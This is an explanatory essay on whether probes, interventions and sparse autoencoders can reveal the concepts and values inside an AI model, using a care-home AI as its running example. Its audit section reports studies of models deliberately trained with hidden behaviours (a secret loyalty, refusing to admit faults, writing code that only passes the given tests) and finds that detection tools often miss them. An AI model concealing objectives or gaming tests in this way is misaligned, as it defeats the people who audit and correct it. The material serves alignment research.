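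Now suppose an AI predicts the same meals without a concept of loneliness, using hidden variables that fully explain why breakfasts help to predict suppers. Once these variables are fixed, nothing else connects the two meals. So if the variables didn't determine whether a resident was lonely, the breakfasts would sometimes indicate that a resident was lonely while the suppers indicated the opposite. This almost never happens, so one can calculate loneliness from the AI's variables with only a small error.

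This is a much stronger reason to expect a translation than the fact that two systems usually agree. But the conditions are demanding, because an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity that can be calculated from either observation accounts for the whole connection between them. *Natural Latents* says that even an approximate natural latent may not exist, and that the interesting cases are usually approximate. If lonely residents ate normally and hid their feelings, their meals would reveal nothing about loneliness, and the theorem would give no guarantee about it.

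Researchers don't yet know how often the conditions hold for the things people value. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, in which an AI's internal variables are neither more detailed nor more general versions of human concepts, and people might not recognise them as concepts. They did not claim to know that AIs would be like this. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests a more hopeful answer.

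Matching variables may also not always be right. If the resident who worries about her husband's ghost stopped believing in ghosts, she might decide that she really wanted to honour his memory, or she might drop the wish altogether. People revise their values like this when their picture of the world changes, and they may want a say in how it happens. Matching two models mathematically doesn't show which revision they would choose.

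The vault problem remains even if the translation is perfect in every case that people can check. The AI's variables might determine both where the diamond is and what a person watching the video would believe. A function that reports the diamond's location and one that reports the person's belief would then give the same answers in all those cases, but the tester wants the one that reports the location.

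## Can looking inside a model reveal the concepts its choices depend on?

So far the care-home tester has watched the AI's choices and asked it questions. If she can also inspect its internal states, she can look for her own concepts there and check whether the AI's choices depend on them. She might also find features she has no concept for. Researchers have tools for all of this, but every tool relies on an assumption about how models represent concepts.

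### Finding a concept and showing that the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states to detect a concept the tester already has. The tester could record the AI's internal state for each of 1,000 residents, label the residents as sedated or not, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new residents, the states contain information about sedation.

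The AI may still not use that information. Suppose its internal state for a plan includes the number of calm residents, c, and the number of sedated residents, s. Plan A keeps five residents calm without sedating anyone, and plan B keeps six calm by sedating four of them.

| How the AI scores a plan | Plan A (c = 5, s = 0) | Plan B (c = 6, s = 4) | Choice | Choice after someone sets s to 0 in plan B |
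|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 6 | B | B |
| c − s | 5 | 2 | A | B |

A probe for sedation works perfectly on both AIs, but only the second one's choice depends on sedation, as the last column shows. An intervention changes an internal state to see what happens to the output. It provides much better evidence that a model uses a concept than a probe does.

But the tester has to be clear about what she wants to show. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a feature may predict a text's sentiment, let someone steer the sentiment of the model's writing, or carry the model's own judgment of sentiment, and each claim needs its own test. When researchers amplified one component, a model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence that the component can steer the model, but it doesn't show which of the model's ordinary answers depend on that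 component.

An intervention can also create the effect it seems to reveal. Suppose one number in the model's state, x, is 2 for sedated residents and 0 for others, but nothing later in the model uses it. Another number, y, can affect the choice but is always 0 in ordinary use. A researcher might use the diagonal between x and y to represent sedation, since it also separates the two groups. To make an unsedated resident's state look sedated, she moves it along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is as far along as a sedated resident's (2, 0). The AI's choice changes, but only because she has moved y.

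Makelov and colleagues called results like this interpretability illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that they are facts about how networks work and are inevitable in practice. That may be right, but a tester wants to know what the AI's choices depend on in ordinary use, so she should at least check that the altered state resembles one the model reaches by itself.

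Probes also require the tester to have the concept already. She can't train one to find the pattern in how residents move before they fall, because she doesn't know which residents to label.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

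Each direction d is a feature, each z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Developers train the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which less than 1 percent are active for any one input. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", and one that responds to "freind" and "recieve" gets "typos".

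Developers don't have to specify which concepts an autoencoder should find. But the method assumes that concepts are directions and that a few of them add up to the model's state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every resident who is well also says so, a single direction for both reproduces the state just as well with one feature instead of two. The preference test failed for the same reason. The autoencoder has an advantage over that test, though, because developers can train it on any text the model can process, which would include many stories about people who hide an illness. The tester had only the scenarios she had thought of.

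An autoencoder can still miss most of the features in the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. But three of them found 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best found 43 percent, and these were mostly the most common ones. So if the tester finds no feature for sedation, that is only weak evidence that the AI doesn't have one.

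### Labels that fit the examples

Even when a tester finds a feature with a sensible label, the label may fit only the examples someone happened to inspect. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units of an early language model. One unit responded to questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, to events with dates in Wikipedia passages, and to people taking things out of briefcases and pockets in novels. Across four collections of text, the units they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each, and randomly chosen directions looked about as meaningful as the units. The patterns differed partly because each collection covers a narrow range of sentences. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), another cause is looking only at the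 inputs that activate a unit most, which is an unreliable way to judge a label.

A feature's label can also suggest that the feature responds to a concept more reliably than it does. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. When people compared new texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples, they judged 79 percent of the new texts indistinguishable, so poorly matched texts don't explain most of the failures.

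That is only 6 percent of the well-labelled features, but the study had already excluded about four fifths of the features it sampled, including those too rare to test. One known cause is that a narrow feature can replace a broad one, so a feature for mathematics may stay inactive when a feature for algebra is active. A tester who monitored a feature labelled "resident in pain" might likewise miss everyone with toothache.

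Language models now write most of these labels, and other language models grade them. Kim and colleagues warn that different models often write contradictory labels for the same feature. Their system compares three label-writing models and three grading methods, treats agreement as a sign of reliability, and helps a person decide what to inspect. They acknowledge that agreement may reflect only a shared bias. If a feature tracks something that people have no word for, all three models might well choose the same nearest word.

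High scores also don't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near random values throughout training, though one version still had room to learn because its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their labels, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well in tests of detecting concepts and editing facts.

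Some newer tools describe an internal state in ordinary language instead of listing features. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that identifying what is in a state doesn't explain why the model acted as it did. Similarly, a probe can detect information in a state, but it takes an intervention to test whether the model's behavior depends on that information.

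### Swapped labels

Two sets of labels can also fit equally well. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a person if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Here m is the model, h is the person's own reasoning, and τ translates from the model's terms into the person's. Running the model and then translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and then having the person work out the answer.

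They use Latin number words to illustrate the difficulty. In their example, a model receives a picture of a 0 or a 1 and has to say whether the number is even. It has two internal variables between the picture and the answer, and its developers have named them "nulla" (none) and "unum" (one).

| Picture | Model A: nulla, unum | Model B: nulla, unum | Both models answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | even |
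| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | odd |

Model B swaps the two variables, but the rest of the model compensates, so it always answers correctly. Translating its "unum" as "zero" and its "nulla" as "one" is also consistent with every answer, so the answers alone can't show which translation is right.

Wrong labels are easy to fix when the variables stand for numbers. Someone shows the model a picture of a 0, sees which variable is active, and renames the variables if necessary. Suppose the AI in the care home has one variable for contented residents and another for sedated ones, and predicts a quiet evening from either. The tester could swap the two labels by mistake, and every prediction about quiet evenings would still make sense. To find her mistake, she needs some residents she knows are sedated, and she must already think of sedation as different from contentment.

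Barbiero and colleagues add that checking the equation on some inputs doesn't guarantee it for others. Even a picture with only 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to check one by one. Checking becomes practical if a few concepts summarise everything in the picture that matters for the answer, since one check then covers every picture with the same summary. But the tester is trying to find out whether her concepts summarise everything that matters for the AI's answer, so she can't assume they do.

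### Different features from the same model

If an autoencoder found a model's own concepts, a second autoencoder should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

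Autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B from different starting values, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 percent of them. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, they shared 42 percent. When nine autoencoders were trained on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had sensible labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A tester who trained only one autoencoder would therefore miss meaningful features that another would have found. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the starting values change, though broader groups of related features are more stable.

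The length of the list also affects which concepts appear on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A short list might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A longer list might have nine, one for each combination. Training favours the longer list because it needs only one active feature at a time, even though "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

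The team found this in a real language model by training another autoencoder on the features of a large one. A feature for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only such components, another model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. Short lists, by contrast, leave things out. A list of 1,536 features included one for the phrase "make sure" that a list of 768 lacked. Leask and colleagues conclude that no length gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. They recommend choosing a length that suits the task.

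Later work makes the instability look less alarming. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. The features that hardly ever reappeared were rarer and more often concerned fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the team removed four times as many.

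The unstable features also covered much the same region of the model's internal space each time, but divided it differently. Similarly, two maps can cover the same town with grids set at different angles, and neither grid is part of the town itself.

Part of the improvement over Paulo and Belrose's figures probably comes from using shorter lists of 16,384 features, since Paulo and Belrose had already found that shorter lists agree more. An average can also hide rare features that may matter to the tester. A feature that is active only when a resident is dying would hardly affect the model's predictions overall, but it might be the one she most needs to know about.

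Training on more data helps, but the usual scores don't show how much is needed. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reproduced the model's internal states nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of its features closely matched that autoencoder's features. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

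Even with an agreed list of features, a tester may not be able to tell which of them are active. Suppose the list contains "calm" as the direction (1, 0), "well" as (0, 1) and "contented" as (1, 1). The state (2, 1) is two parts calm and one part well, but it is also one part calm and one part contented. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so the tester can't tell from the state whether "well" is active.

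Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that some lists leave this kind of choice open however well the autoencoder reproduces the model's states. They also show that the choice nearly disappears if features that are active together point in clearly different directions and no two features are always active together. Their modified autoencoder learned more stable features from one training run to the next, but these may not be the features the model uses.

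### Concepts that only the machine has

A tester may find a stable feature and show through interventions that the AI's choices depend on it, but have no label that fits. Been Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, compares this to explaining the Korean word *jeong* to someone who doesn't speak Korean. *Jeong* is a feeling somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and can only grow slowly. A foreigner has to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it properly. Kim describes the concepts of people and machines as two overlapping circles. Machines may lack concepts for some of what people value, and may have concepts that people lack.

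She thinks researchers went wrong for years by pretending the circles were the same. For example, they made maps of which pixels mattered to an image classifier, because people understand pixels. In 2018 she and her colleagues found that such maps looked almost the same after they randomised the network's weights, which made its predictions meaningless.

In 2025 Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed coining new words for concepts that people or machines lack. If the care-home staff had a word for the way residents move before a fall, the tester could use it in a preference query. But they would first have to learn what the word meant, and the AI couldn't define it in words they already had.

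A chess experiment by Lisa Schut, Kim and colleagues suggests that people can learn such a concept from examples. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and had never had access to human games. At each point in a game, AlphaZero compares the line of play it chooses with lines it rejects. The team looked for a direction v in its internal states, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

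v · (state on the chosen line) > v · (state on each rejected line)

at every step. They treated each such direction as a possible concept behind a plan.

They then discarded most of these candidates. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training another AI to copy AlphaZero's moves in positions where the concept was strong, then testing it on new positions. This removed 96 percent of the candidates. They tested whether a concept was new by trying to rebuild its direction from patterns in AlphaZero's internal states, first during human games and then during its own games. They kept the concepts that the patterns from its own games rebuilt more accurately. Schut, a former chess champion, removed any silly ones from the rest.

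Top grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions. They then saw what AlphaZero would have played, with no other explanation, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. All of them improved, some significantly, though there were concepts that none of them learned. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. It gained no immediate advantage but dominated the board later. Kim points out that coaches can spend months teaching players this strong one new thing.

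This is the most encouraging evidence that a tester can narrow the gap between her concepts and an AI's by learning the AI's concepts. The study compared each player's moves with their own earlier ones, so some of the gain might come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A player may also have learned a similar concept that leads to the same moves in the positions tested, just as a forager can learn "orange" when his teacher means "chanterelle". Results are also easier to judge in chess than in a care home, because anyone can see who won.

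### What audits have found and missed

Researchers can test whether internal evidence helps to find hidden values by planting some in a model and asking an investigator to find them. In one early test, three of four human teams found a planted objective. In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would rarely admit to, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An investigating AI questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

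The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without using internal states. It had a helper model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal states raised success from about 40 to 47 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. One of these tools pushed models towards honesty, but the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

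Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but two cases show what they can and can't do. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI, which appeared only when someone discussed particular legislation. Without extra tools, the investigator found it in one of 16 attempts on one version of the model. With an autoencoder, it noticed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight. (The helper model's fragments did better still, with 15.)

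Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never tried the kind of problem the model cheated on.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding what is unusual in a model. It uses features from a panel of reference models to reconstruct the suspect model's internal states, then trains an autoencoder on what they fail to reconstruct. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a made-up dessert brand and defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles. The autoencoder's features were 5 to 22 times more active when a model was pursuing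 its planted objective than in comparison answers. Suppressing those features eliminated the behaviour.

This method could help a tester find a feature that she and other models lack, much as the robot arm requested a new feature when none of its own explained a push. But the researchers already had answers that showed the planted objective, and a tester who doesn't know what to look for has no such collection. The method would also miss an unwelcome feature that the reference models shared.

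Researchers planted all of these behaviours, and models may have less distinct representations of values they developed in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on planted behaviours will also succeed on natural ones.

Evidence from inside a model may be most useful for choosing what to test next. The care-home tester's 100 random queries had a 37 percent chance of missing a mismatch that only one query in 100 would expose. Suppose she finds a feature that affects the AI's choices, and searches for pairs of plans that look equal to her but differ greatly in that feature. If one in five of those pairs exposes the mismatch, ten queries have only about an 11 percent chance of missing it.

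She doesn't need a name for the feature to do this, and it doesn't matter much if another autoencoder would have produced different features. If a clue is mistaken, she wastes a few queries. If the AI prefers one of two plans that seemed equal to her, she can study what happens to the residents under each and may learn to recognise a difference she had never noticed.
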